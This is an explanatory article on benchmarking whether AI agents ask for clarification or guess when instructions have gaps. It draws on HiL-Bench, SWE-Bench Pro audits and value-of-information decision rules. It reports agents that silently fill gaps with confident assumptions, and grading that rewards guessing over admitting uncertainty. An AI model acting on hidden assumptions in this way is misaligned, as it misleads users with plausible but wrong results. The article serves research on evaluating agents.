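# Measuring when AI agents should ask for clarification rather than guess

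## What an agent can do when its instructions have a gap

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a file editor or a database. A person writes its instructions in ordinary language and often leaves out something the work depends on. In one test task, the agent has to count the "quick pit stops" in a database, but neither the request nor the database gives the cutoff in seconds for a quick stop. The task comes from HiL-Bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) from the company Scale AI that measures whether agents ask for help when they need it. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 tasks with such gaps, half of them database questions and half programming jobs.

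On the database tasks, the agent can inspect the tables, look up business definitions and run queries through software called the harness. The harness gives the model the request and a list of tools. When the model replies with a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to what the model has already seen, and prompts the model again. This loop repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of steps. The harness also determines whether the agent can ask questions. In HiL-Bench it includes a tool called ask_human, and according to Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the opening prompt tells the agent that a knowledgeable person is available through that tool.

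### The agent's options

Suppose the agent has found the pit stops and now needs a meaning for "quick". It can search business notes it has not opened yet, which may contain a definition. This takes a few steps but no one's time. In this task, the search finds no definition. The agent could still work out how long pit stops usually take, but the usual time is not the user's cutoff for "quick".

It can ask. One short answer settles the matter, at the price of an interruption.

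An agent can choose its own threshold for a vague word like "quick", finish the work and say in its answer that it took the word to mean, for example, under 25 seconds. The user can then correct the assumption, but only after the agent has done the work. Some people prefer this. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests of how far chatbots leave people in control, generally counts a clarifying question as the better behavior. But the paper concedes that experienced users may know a request is ambiguous and still want the most useful single reply, assumptions included, rather than a delay.

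The agent can also pick the same threshold without telling the user. The query runs and returns a number. A threshold of 22 seconds might return a different number, but that query would also run without errors, so nothing in the environment reveals that the agent made a choice on the user's behalf. Trinh and colleagues report that current agents usually do this when a specification is unclear, filling the gap with a confident assumption and producing something plausible and wrong.

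The agent can also stop and report that it cannot finish the task as written. This makes sense when a wrong answer would do damage and nobody is available to clarify. For a task like counting pit stops, stopping mostly leaves the user without an answer.

### Kinds of gap

A gap is information the task needs that is missing, ambiguous or contradictory in the material the agent received. Trinh and colleagues sort the 1,131 gaps in their benchmark into these three categories.

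*Missing information* (42% of the gaps) means that a value the work requires appears nowhere. The pit-stop threshold is one example. Another is a programming task in which a parser (code that reads structured text) must use a fallback value when it fails, but the specification never gives that value.

*Ambiguous requests* (36%) have several readings, each leading to a different result. For example, which countries pass a filter for "countries in the Middle East" depends on who is asking.

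*Contradictory information* (22%) means that two statements cannot both be true. In one database request, the user asks for statistics about schools in northern California but then names schools in southern California.

These categories overlap. "Quick" could count as either an ambiguous word or a missing number. Trinh and colleagues include among their ambiguous cases a programming task that most readers would call contradictory, in which one requirement is to show any change to the default country in the interface and another is to ignore such changes once the component has loaded. The label matters little, since the agent needs an answer from outside in either case.

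A more useful distinction is whether the agent can fill the gap itself or needs a person to do it. If the request does not say which table holds the pit stops, the agent can check the list of tables. Agents have become much better at finding such information on their own. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, at first relied on its harness to retrieve snippets of code for the model. According to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026), the developers then gave the model a search tool, and over about a year the model went from barely being able to gather its own context to searching through several layers of files for it. Each such improvement leaves fewer questions worth asking a person.

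An agent can fill other gaps by following convention. A programmer who does not know how many times to retry a failed connection will probably choose three, and nobody will mind. HiL-Bench excludes these gaps because an experienced developer could guess the answer. The gaps it keeps require information that only a person can supply, such as what limit this user wants or which of two conflicting rules takes precedence. The agent can't find this information by searching, because nobody wrote it down where the agent can read it.

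At first, an agent cannot tell whether a missing definition is in a file it has not opened or is known only to a person. It has to search to find out, and it has to judge when it has searched enough.

### Selective escalation

Trinh and colleagues want to measure a skill they call selective escalation, which means asking a person only about the gaps that the agent cannot resolve by looking or by inference. The agent must notice that something is missing, which is hard when a plausible default is readily available, and it must separately recognize that it cannot find the answer itself.

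An agent under-asks when it fails to ask a question the task needed, and over-asks when it asks the user questions the task did not need. Over-asking is also a problem because, as Trinh and colleagues remark, using an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand.

An agent can ask needless questions and make bad guesses in the same run. If it asks which table holds the pit stops, then settles on 25 seconds without asking, it has bothered the user with something it could have looked up and guessed at the one thing only the user knew. Changing how often the agent asks would not fix this, because it needs to ask about different things. In the grading scheme of Sturgeon and colleagues, which reflects the same concern on a smaller scale, a chatbot that asks a clarifying question still loses four of its ten points if the question misses the most critical unknown.

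### Question tools in current products

Commercial coding agents already have ways to ask for clarification. Claude Code uses a tool named AskUserQuestion, which was Anthropic's third design. According to Anthropic, the developers first attached a list of questions to the plan that the agent submits for approval, but this confused the model because the user's answers might conflict with the plan. They then told the model to write its questions in a fixed text format, but it kept adding sentences or dropping options. The third design worked. It is a separate tool that the model can call at any point, which shows the user a set of options and halts the agent's loop until the user replies.

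By default, the question stays open indefinitely. Anthropic's documentation also describes an optional time limit of one, five or ten minutes. If the user hasn't answered by then, the harness sends the model a message that the user may be away, and the model proceeds on its own judgment, so it may still act on an assumption after asking.

Other products handle the waiting differently. In the code editor Cursor (renamed Grok Build on 30 November 2026, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026), the agent can keep reading files, making edits and running commands while a question is open, and it uses the answer when it arrives, according to the release note *Subagents, Skills, and Image Generation*. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a tool called request_user_input. An earlier version allowed it only in a special planning mode, according to a change note by Cunningham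 in *Agent IDE*, a copy of the Codex source code. Vaughan's *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026) describes a later version with asynchronous questions and a setting that removes the tool for sessions with no person present. Google's agent Jules has a mode, announced in Google's *Interactive Plan* (2025), in which it reads the code, asks what it needs to know and refines a plan with the user before it writes a solution.

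These differences affect comparisons between agents, because the same model may ask in one harness and guess in another that gives it no way to ask. The harness's prompt probably matters as well. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* ranks the passages on autonomy and persistence among the most critical parts of the prompt, along with those on exploring the code, and a model told to persist may be more likely to continue without asking.

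Asking about a gap is also different from requesting approval, though both interrupt the user. OpenAI's Codex glossary defines an approval request as the agent asking to allow a restricted action, and Anthropic's developer guide likewise treats a request to use a tool and a clarifying question as separate events. An agent may need permission to delete a file even when it knows exactly what to do, and having full permissions doesn't help it work out what "quick" means. Counting approval requests therefore doesn't measure how well an agent handles gaps.

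### From shared initiative to long-running agents

The problem is older than language models. In 1999 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz set out principles for mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the user or the program can lead. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) traces current work on clarification back to two of them. One concerns "uncertainty about a user's goals", and the other recommends "dialog to resolve key uncertainties", taking into account the burden of that dialog. Horvitz was responding to the software assistants of his day, which he criticized for "poor guessing about the goals and needs of users" (quoted in Sturgeon and colleagues).

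Later researchers built datasets around the idea, mostly for search and question answering. In 2018 Sudha Rao and Hal Daumé III ranked candidate questions about posts on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, by how informative the likely answers would be. Two datasets followed in 2020: ClariQ, for clarifying questions in open-ended dialogue, and AmbigQA, for factual questions with more than one reading. Trinh and colleagues place both among tests of whether a model can identify ambiguity. Asking a clarifying question in these settings causes little disruption, because the user is already waiting for a reply and the system has not yet done anything that a wrong interpretation would spoil.

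Asking and guessing both have greater drawbacks when an agent is doing the work. The agent may discover the gap only after it has edited a dozen files, when the user has turned to something else, so a question interrupts them both. A silent guess can also do more damage, because the agent builds further steps on top of it. Older tests do not cover this situation because, as Trinh and colleagues note, their tasks usually contain at most one gap, which is visible in the request from the start.

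### How a coding benchmark works

Most evidence about agents comes from benchmarks in which each task consists of a request, an environment and a check on the finished work. In SWE-Bench Pro, from which HiL-Bench takes its programming tasks, the request is an issue from the code-hosting site GitHub, meaning a report of a fault or missing feature in a real software project. The environment is that project's code, which the agent can read, edit and run. The agent passes the task if its changed code passes tests it has not seen. BIRD, the source of HiL-Bench's database tasks, pairs questions in plain English with databases. The agent submits a query, and the benchmark compares the query's results with those of a correct reference query.

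A language model rarely does a task the same way twice, so benchmarks often run each task several times. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k runs succeeds. HiL-Bench reports pass@3, so an agent passes a task even if it fails two of the three runs. A stricter measure, pass^k, counts a task only if all k runs succeed. The two measures can differ widely. If an agent has a 60% chance of success on every run, which is the chance a user gets by running the task once, and the runs are independent, then its pass@3 is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, while its pass^3 is 0.6³, or about 22%.

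## Why a score for correct work cannot show whether the agent judged well

Benchmarks like SWE-Bench Pro and BIRD check only the finished work, not where the agent got a value that its instructions left out. Their tasks are also meant to include everything the agent needs. When they do, an agent that would ask a good question if something were missing behaves exactly like one that never asks.

A benchmark made only of complete tasks would have ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 as equals. In HiL-Bench, each model passed 86.0% of the database tasks when Scale AI supplied all the missing information at the start. When the models had to ask for it, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 5.3% and GPT-5.4 passed 17.3%.

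Leaving information out gives the agent something to judge. But if the benchmark still scores only the result, the score mixes up several things.

### Ability and luck in one number

Suppose each task has one gap. The agent passes if it works with the right value for the gap and also does the rest of the work correctly. If these two things are independent, then

pass rate = c × g

where g is the chance that the agent works with the right value, and c is the chance that it does the rest correctly.

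An agent's pass rate is the product of two unknowns, the probability c that it does the rest of the work correctly and the probability g that it gets the missing value right, so the pass rate alone can't determine either one. An agent that never asks, but guesses the missing value correctly 80% of the time and does the rest of the work correctly 90% of the time, passes 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of tasks. A weaker programmer that always asks and always gets the right answer has c = 0.72 and g = 1, so it also passes 72%. So does an agent with c = 0.8 and g = 0.9.

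A developer who wants to improve these agents needs to know which one guesses and which one asks. The guessing agent's score would rise to 90% if it started asking, but asking more questions would not help the other agent, which fails at the programming itself.

Putting more gaps in each task does not solve this. With four independent gaps, the guessing agent gets all four values right 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time, and its pass rate falls to about 37%. That makes guessing a worse strategy, but an agent that always asks and does the work correctly about 37% of the time would get the same score.

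A benchmark can measure c separately by running the same tasks with the missing information supplied. If the agent passes 90% of those and 72% of the tasks with gaps, then g is 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8. But g still combines asking with guessing. If the agent asks about a share a of the gaps and guesses the rest with a chance h of being right, then

g = a + (1 − a) × h

An agent that never asks and guesses right 80% of the time has g = 0.8. An agent that asks about half the gaps and guesses right 60% of the time on the other half also has g = 0.8. Telling them apart requires evaluating the questions themselves, as HiL-Bench does with its Ask-F1 score.

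### What repeated runs do to a guess

Running each task several times looks like a way to expose luck. Whether it does depends on how the benchmark combines the runs.

Suppose a gap has two equally likely readings, and the agent does everything else perfectly. The table compares three ways of handling the gap over many such tasks.

| What the agent does | One run | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
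| Guesses afresh in each run | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Makes the same guess in every run | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Asks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the agent guesses afresh on each run, it fails all three only 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time, so its pass@3 is 87.5%. It trails the asking agent by 50 points on a single run but by only 12.5 points on pass@3, so reporting the best of three runs favors guessing. The best run is also useful only if somebody can pick it out. The benchmark can do so because it has the reference answer, but a user who gets three different counts of quick pit stops has no reference answer to check them against.

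Pass^3 gives a much lower score to an agent that guesses afresh each time, since all three guesses have to be right. But it doesn't lower the score of an agent that always falls back on the same default, which looks perfectly consistent even though it gets half of the tasks wrong every time.

In HiL-Bench, which reports pass@3, a second or third attempt at a guess rarely helps, because the benchmark leaves out guessable gaps.

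### Why guessing pays when only the answer counts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models confidently state falsehoods partly because most tests grade them the way many exams grade students, with one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

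Under this kind of grading, an answer with any chance of being right has an expected score above zero, while "I don't know" always scores zero, so abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. Even a random date, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than a blank. Kalai and colleagues include requests for clarification among the responses that get no credit. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine, including the coding benchmark SWE-bench, gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit. A journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), keeps the claim that accuracy-based evaluations reward unwarranted guessing.

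The same argument applies to an agent that has nobody to ask. If it stops and writes "which cutoff do you mean?", it submits no query and fails the task, while picking 25 seconds gives it a chance of passing.

If the harness does supply someone to answer, the agent has the opposite incentive. Asking replaces a guess with a known value, and a score for the result alone doesn't penalize the question. The best policy is then to ask about everything, including the name of a table that the agent could have looked up. So scoring only the result encourages guessing in one harness and needless questions in the other, instead of selective escalation.

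Kalai and colleagues propose a fix for question-and-answer tests. The instructions would state a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If the test-taker has a chance p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point, so a guess that is right 80% of the time has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points and the same guess has an expected score of 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. The test-taker should then abstain.

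This would make a reckless guess visible in the score, but it covers only part of what an agent needs to do. "I don't know" scores zero whether or not the test-taker could have named the one fact needed to answer. An agent that asks for that fact can then finish the job, which is better than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues also exclude ambiguous requests from their formal definition of an error. Their example is a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. The incentive to guess is still there, because it depends only on the test-taker being unsure which answer will earn the point.

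### Accidental gaps in coding benchmarks

Ordinary coding benchmarks contain unintended gaps. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that audits runs a benchmark has already marked as passed. A language-model agent lists the requirements in the task description and writes new tests for any that the run may have violated. The tool keeps a new test only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it. A second agent then checks that the task description asks for the behavior being tested.

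Sometimes the description doesn't state the requirement. Yao and colleagues call an unstated requirement ambiguous if most of the models that passed the task did not meet it. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks (about a quarter) in the coding benchmark DeepSWE have underspecified descriptions, even though its authors wrote the tasks from scratch instead of taking them from old GitHub issues.

In one of these tasks, the agent has to add a flag called is_following_end to a window that displays a log, but the description never defines the flag. It could mean that the view is at the bottom of the log, or that the view is at the bottom and automatic scrolling is on. The two meanings differ only when automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution uses the second meaning, while all 30 audited runs used the first. All 30 passed anyway, because the official tests check the flag's starting value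 only with automatic scrolling on.

In another task, a monitoring program counts successful checks until a failed service has recovered. The description doesn't say whether the program should reset the counter before or after it reports the recovery. The reference solution reports a count of 0. All seven audited runs reported 2, and all passed.

Asking a question would have been reasonable in both tasks but would not have changed the score. Rerunning the tasks probably would not have revealed the guess either, since the choice was the same in every run. Both tasks are real examples of the middle row of the table above.

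The figure of 29 is an estimate. Yao and colleagues use the models as stand-ins for a reasonable reader, but they concede that a model may understand an unstated requirement and still skip it, because training on test results doesn't reward behavior that no test checks. Several models may also share the same misreading. Some of the 29 descriptions may therefore be clear enough. The audit may also have missed some unclear descriptions, because the count comes from a scaled-down version that examined only a few runs per task.

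TestJack includes only runs that passed, so it provides little evidence about gaps that make agents fail. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers these in an audit of the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated pipeline with a researcher's final review labeled 200 tasks as broken, and a separate review by software engineers labeled 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. In one of the audit's four main categories, the task description omits a requirement that the hidden tests enforce and the agent could not reasonably infer. The agent has to guess, and the tests then check whether it guessed right.

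OpenAI traces the problem to where the tasks come from. People wrote the original issues for other people, often as part of a long exchange between a project's maintainers and contributors. The benchmark includes the issue but gives the agent no chance to reply.

According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score only 70%, so at least 10 of the 80 points must come from broken tasks. Those passes aren't necessarily lucky guesses, because OpenAI also counts a task as broken if its tests are weak enough for an incomplete fix to pass, and the two cases can't be told apart from the score.

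An agent can also guess right because the answer was in its training data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, an audit of an older set of coding tasks, found that models trained on the problems were more likely to succeed because they had extra information needed to pass underspecified tests. A right guess on a public benchmark may therefore come from training exposure rather than luck or good judgment, and it does not show how the agent will do on private code.

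### Why completing the instructions is not enough

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) examines what happens when benchmark designers add missing information to a task description. When the description leaves out a name that the hidden tests use, the agent has to guess it. But if the designers fill the gap with details from the reference solution, they may give away decisions that the agent was supposed to make itself.

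One task, for example, adds language-and-region detection to the automation tool Ansible. The hidden tests call a function named get_best_parsable_locale, so an agent could write a good function, name it something else and fail. A short hint gives the function's name, its file and the inputs it takes. The full hint, thirteen times as long, also gives the shell command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise, which leaves the agent little to design.

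The experiments tested three language models on tasks from several benchmarks, varying how much information the hints gave. Of 68 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 7 without hints, 15 with only the names, 20 with short hints like the one for Ansible, and 49 with descriptions of the required behavior added.

The last jump may be unreliable. In a separate comparison, with similar descriptions in a different format, the same model solved only 19 of the 68 tasks. GPT 5.6 Luna, a stronger model, solved 38 tasks without hints, 50 with the short hints and 39 with the longer ones. Each model attempted each task only once in each condition, so some of these differences may be noise.

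Even with cleaner data, the number of solved tasks would not show why a hint helped. The hint may have removed a pointless guess or supplied part of the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* makes this point and also uses a language model to judge the content of the hints. The model found no solution content in the names and input lists, but a good deal in the detailed descriptions of behavior. The paper recommends the short hints, limited to names that the code and the tests share.

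Giving every agent a hint about missing information is a sensible compromise for a test of programming ability. It doesn't help measure whether an agent knows when to ask, because an agent that would never have noticed the gap gets the hint too. To measure that, the designer can leave the gap in place and release the information only when the agent asks for it.

Not every accidental gap in a task's instructions is suitable for measuring when an agent should ask. A user who wants language detection probably doesn't care what the function is called. The name matters only because a hidden test uses it, and an agent working for a real person would be right to choose one without asking.

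### When a right guess is enough

Someone who only wants the work done could object that it doesn't matter whether the agent judged well. If the agent used the right cutoff for a quick pit stop, the count is correct even though the agent didn't ask, and the user avoided an interruption. On this view, a score for the result measures exactly what the user wants.

Choosing good defaults is a skill, and much of what looks like guessing is inference from evidence. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added afterwards, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project.

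In one example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. The logs show that the first payment usually went through and only the confirmation was lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. An agent that reads the logs can work out that it has to check for an existing charge before retrying. Asking the owner might not help, because the owner hasn't realized this.

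Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 64 tasks in which the user doesn't know some of the requirements but the agent can discover all of them in the project. Scoring the result works well there because the evidence determines the right answer and the benchmark is meant to test whether the agent can find it.

The objection is weaker when only a person can supply the missing information. If the person who wrote a test took "quick" to mean under 25 seconds, an agent that always assumes 25 will pass the test every time, but it will always give the wrong count to a user who meant 22. Passing shows that the agent's default matched one person's intention, whereas an agent that asks can adapt to each user.

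The score also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. Suppose the guessing agent from the earlier example does 100 tasks. Its work is sound on 90 of them, but 18 of those start from a wrong guess. The user receives 90 results that run without errors and look equally good, but one in five is wrong. Checking the code may not help, because the code correctly does something the user didn't ask for. Counting the 10 tasks with unsound work, the guessing agent fails 28. The asking agent also fails 28 out of 100, but all of its failures are mistakes in the work itself. Ordinary tests and reviews have at least some chance of catching those, since the user and the agent agree on what the result should be.

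Finally, right-or-wrong grading treats all failures as equally bad. A blank answer, a wrong count of pit stops and a shop that charges its customers twice all score zero. A guess that is right 80% of the time may be acceptable for the pit stops, where the user can change the number and run the query again, but it would be unacceptable for the payments.

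## When a question is worth its cost

A benchmark designer needs a standard for when an agent should ask a question. The examples of the pit stops and the double-charged customers suggest that this standard must depend on how likely the agent's guess is to be right, how much damage a wrong guess would do, and how much trouble the question would cause.

### The ask-or-guess rule

Suppose the agent's best guess is right with probability p. A wrong guess costs L and a question costs c, both in the same unit, such as minutes of the user's time. An agent that guesses pays L only when the guess is wrong, so guessing costs (1 − p) × L on average. Asking costs c. The agent should therefore ask when

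(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose a wrong guess means an hour of rework, and a question takes ten minutes of the user's time, including the time to get back to what they were doing. If the agent is 70% sure, guessing leads to 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes of rework on average, so it should ask. At 90%, the average falls to 6 minutes, so it should guess. The two options take the same time on average when the agent is about 83% sure (1 − 10/60).

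Higher stakes raise this threshold. If charging customers twice would leave a shop with 50 hours of refunds and complaints, L is 3,000 minutes, and the agent needs to be more than 99.7% sure before it skips a ten-minute question. In the pit-stop example, L depends on whether the agent states its assumption. If it does, the user can correct a wrong cutoff in perhaps five minutes, so even a guess with a 50% chance of being right takes less time on average than asking. If it doesn't, the user may publish the wrong count.

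Kalai and colleagues propose a confidence threshold for question-and-answer tests that works in a similar way, except that the test's designer picks it, whereas the threshold here follows from L and c.

Designers rarely know L and c for real users, but they can choose tasks where the exact values hardly matter. If the agent has almost no chance of guessing right, it should ask whenever a wrong result is worse for the user than a question. HiL-Bench comes close to this by excluding gaps that an agent could fill by guessing. If the agent can easily look the answer up, or its guess is nearly certain to be right, asking is a mistake at any realistic c, and the task can serve as a control. Tasks in between are harder to grade. If a wrong guess would waste an hour and the guess is 80% likely to be right, the agent should ask when a question takes ten minutes and guess when it takes fifteen. Two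 reasonable graders could disagree about which figure is correct.

### Looking before asking

The agent can often search before it decides. Let a search cost e and settle the matter with probability s. An agent that searches first, and asks only if the search fails, pays e + (1 − s) × c on average. That is less than c when

e < s × c

Suppose asking the user takes 10 minutes and searching for the answer takes two. If the search works half the time, searching first takes 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 minutes on average. If it works only one time in ten, searching first takes 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 minutes on average, so the agent should ask right away.

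When guessing loses less time on average than asking, the agent should search first only if the search would save more time than it takes. At 90% confidence, a guess loses 6 minutes on average. The two-minute search would save half of that, so the agent should search first and guess if it finds nothing. At 98% confidence, a guess loses only 1.2 minutes on average, which is less than the search takes, so the agent should guess without searching.

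A failed search also makes the next one less likely to succeed, because the answer may not be there. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, work out when to stop searching. In one of their examples, there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search therefore has a 30% chance of success. After four failures, the next search has about a 4% chance, and after five, about 2%.

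Whether a 4% chance justifies another search depends on what the search would save. For an agent that has already asked and is waiting for a reply, Wang and colleagues show that searching again is worthwhile when

search cost < chance of success × (cost of answering + expected cost of waiting)

This is the same comparison as e < s × c, with the cost of a question split into the person's time and the wait until they are free. In the example, a search costs 0.1, an answer costs 1 and the expected wait costs 2. The agent should keep searching until it has failed five times.

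### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the answer is correct, prompt and complete. If the user can answer only 80% of the time and otherwise says "I don't know", the question saves 0.8 × (1 − p) × L. At p = 0.8 this is 9.6 minutes, so a question that takes ten minutes is no longer worth asking, though it would be with a reliable user. A slow reply increases c by the time lost to the delay. An incomplete reply may require a second question, which adds another c.

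The agent also needs an accurate estimate of p. An agent that assigns 90% confidence to its guesses but is right only 60% of the time will skip a question that would have saved 24 minutes on average.

When nobody is available to answer, *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends restricting the agent to reversible actions, for example by having it work in an isolated copy of the system. The agent may still guess wrong, but L is smaller because the user can undo the result. Irreversible actions would wait for explicit approval. The paper also gives an example in which past experience is a poor basis for guessing. An agent that has processed thousands of refunds under $100 should escalate its first four-figure one. More money is at stake, and the earlier decisions are weak evidence of what the company wants for a refund of that size.

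### The value of information

Decision theorists worked out the general form of this rule decades ago. Its standard references are Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's article *Information Value Theory* (1966). The value of information is how much better the expected outcome becomes when a decision-maker learns a fact before acting:

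value = expected outcome of the best choice after learning the fact − expected outcome of the best choice now

If the information removes all uncertainty, this quantity is the expected value of perfect information. According to *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016), it equals the amount a decision-maker would be willing to pay for that information. In the ask-or-guess problem, a perfect answer reduces the expected loss from (1 − p) × L to zero. The answer is therefore worth (1 − p) × L, and the agent should ask when this exceeds c.

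*A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) shows that perfect information can't lower the expected outcome before its cost is counted. A decision-maker who learns something useless can still make the same choice they would have made without it. In this theory, asking a question can therefore be a mistake only because of its cost.

An agent can also be very uncertain about something that isn't worth asking about. Suppose it thinks the user is equally likely to want the pit-stop count for a slide or for a spreadsheet. Asking would remove one bit of uncertainty but wouldn't change the query. The agent is 90% sure of the cutoff, so asking about that would remove only about 0.47 bits. But if a wrong cutoff wastes an hour, asking saves six minutes on average.

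This matters for methods that reward agents for reducing uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trains agents to ask questions with high expected information gain, meaning a large expected drop in uncertainty about the user's goal. That works well if every difference between goals calls for a different action. Otherwise, training may reward the agent for asking about the slide. M R and colleagues instead value questions by their effect on the outcome. In their example, a user requests a picture of a family at breakfast, and the assistant could ask about the food or the wood of the table. If the picture is for a furniture catalog, the question about the table is probably worth more.

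*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) was an early use of this theory. It ranked StackExchange questions, scoring each candidate by adding up the usefulness of its possible answers, each weighted by its probability. In the main example, someone needs help with a setting on a computer running the Ubuntu operating system. Which version they have is a good question to ask. The make of their wifi card is unlikely to matter, and asking whether they run one exact version and kernel is too specific, because a "no" rules out very little.

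Rao and Daumé found candidate questions by retrieving ten similar posts (including the original) and collecting the questions people had asked there. They used the posters' edits in response as answers. Neural networks then estimated how likely each answer was and how much it would improve the post. The method doesn't penalize asking, so it can pick the best question but can't determine whether to ask it.

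Their evaluation also shows that it is hard to single out one right question. For each of 500 posts, two experts chose the best of ten candidate questions, and their agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed much more (0.58) on which questions were acceptable, and for half of the posts both experts accepted more than three of the same questions. A benchmark that gives credit for only one question would penalize many good ones.

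### Estimating the value with a language model

To apply the theory, an agent needs probabilities for what the user might mean. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) get these from the language model itself in *Value of Information*. In their medical task, the model assigns a probability to each of 15 diseases and proposes several yes-or-no questions. It predicts how the patient would answer each question under each disease, then re-estimates the probabilities for each possible answer. The program uses these numbers to calculate how much each question would raise the expected reward of the final diagnosis, then subtracts the cost of asking. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or gives its diagnosis if no question has a positive net value.

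Dong and colleagues paired this task with a guessing game about 100 animals. A correct diagnosis earns 10 points, and a correct animal guess earns 1. A question that raises the chance of being right by five percentage points is therefore worth 0.5 points in diagnosis and 0.05 in the guessing game.

The usual alternative is for the agent to ask questions until it reaches a fixed confidence threshold, such as 90%, whatever the stakes. In one pair of games with a penalty of 0.05 per question, an agent using this rule would have stopped after nine questions in the medical game, 90% confident in a wrong diagnosis. The agent that calculated the value of information asked four more questions and changed its diagnosis. In the animal game, the agent that calculated the value of information stopped after eight questions, 55% confident in the right animal. The threshold agent would have asked nine more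 and given the same answer.

Over many games with GPT-4.1, the value-of-information agent scored 14.14 when a question cost 0.01, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. An agent that asked a fixed 20 questions about each animal and 10 about each disease scored higher than both, at 14.40, because asking many questions works well when each costs so little. At a cost of 0.05, the fixed policy's best score fell to 8.30, and the value-of-information agent scored 9.07.

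With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an agent that asked only when the expected gain exceeded the cost scored −0.96 at a cost of 0.20 per question, while an agent that never asked scored 0. At a cost of 0.10, it scored 1.38, compared with 2.28 for a tuned confidence threshold. Asking only when the expected gain exceeds the cost should never do worse on average than not asking, so the likely cause is that the model's probabilities were wrong and it overestimated what the answers would be worth. This fits Dong and colleagues' finding that the models' confidence matched their accuracy less well in diagnosis than in the animal game. At the three lower costs, their method beat every tuned alternative they tried with this model.

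The same calculation applies to tool calls, where the setting is more structured. A booking tool, for example, may need a date, a destination and a seat class. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025) model the uncertainty about such parameters and choose questions by the expected value of perfect information, with a penalty for redundant questions. A later version of the paper reports 7–39% higher coverage on ambiguous tasks than strong alternatives, while reducing the number of questions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7.

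### When several agents share one person

So far, c has covered only the interruption to one user. Many people now run several agents at once, and one agent's question can delay the answer another is waiting for. Wang and colleagues model this situation. In each period, an agent can search for its missing fact, work on parts of its task that don't depend on that fact, or wait. It can also submit a question, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

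In the model, even a single agent should sometimes ask sooner when it has other work to do than when it has none. For example, an agent choosing a supplier may not know the longest acceptable delivery time. If it still has to calculate the suppliers' prices, it can ask and do the calculations while it waits, whereas searching old orders would delay the calculations. If it has finished them, waiting wastes time and it may do better to search first. In one numerical example, an extra unit of work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, even though the agent behaves optimally in both cases.

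Letting agents withdraw questions has a similar effect. In the same example, it lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but raises the chance that the person has to answer again from 50% to 75%. A low number of questions is therefore weak evidence of good judgment on its own. The best time to ask may also depend on whether the harness lets the agent keep working while it waits for an answer.

When several agents have questions for one person, the best order for answering them depends on the whole set of tasks. Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score calculated from each task separately is always optimal. Their example has an urgent task A, whose answer is probably in the records, and a less urgent task B, whose answer probably isn't. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C, which only the person can resolve, the person should answer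 B first while A's agent searches the records, because that search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C.

In the ask-or-guess rule, c should include the delay that a question causes elsewhere. If the ten-minute question also delays other agents by a total of five minutes, c becomes 15 and the threshold falls from 0.83 to 0.75. An agent that is 80% sure should then guess, but it should ask if the question delays no other agents.

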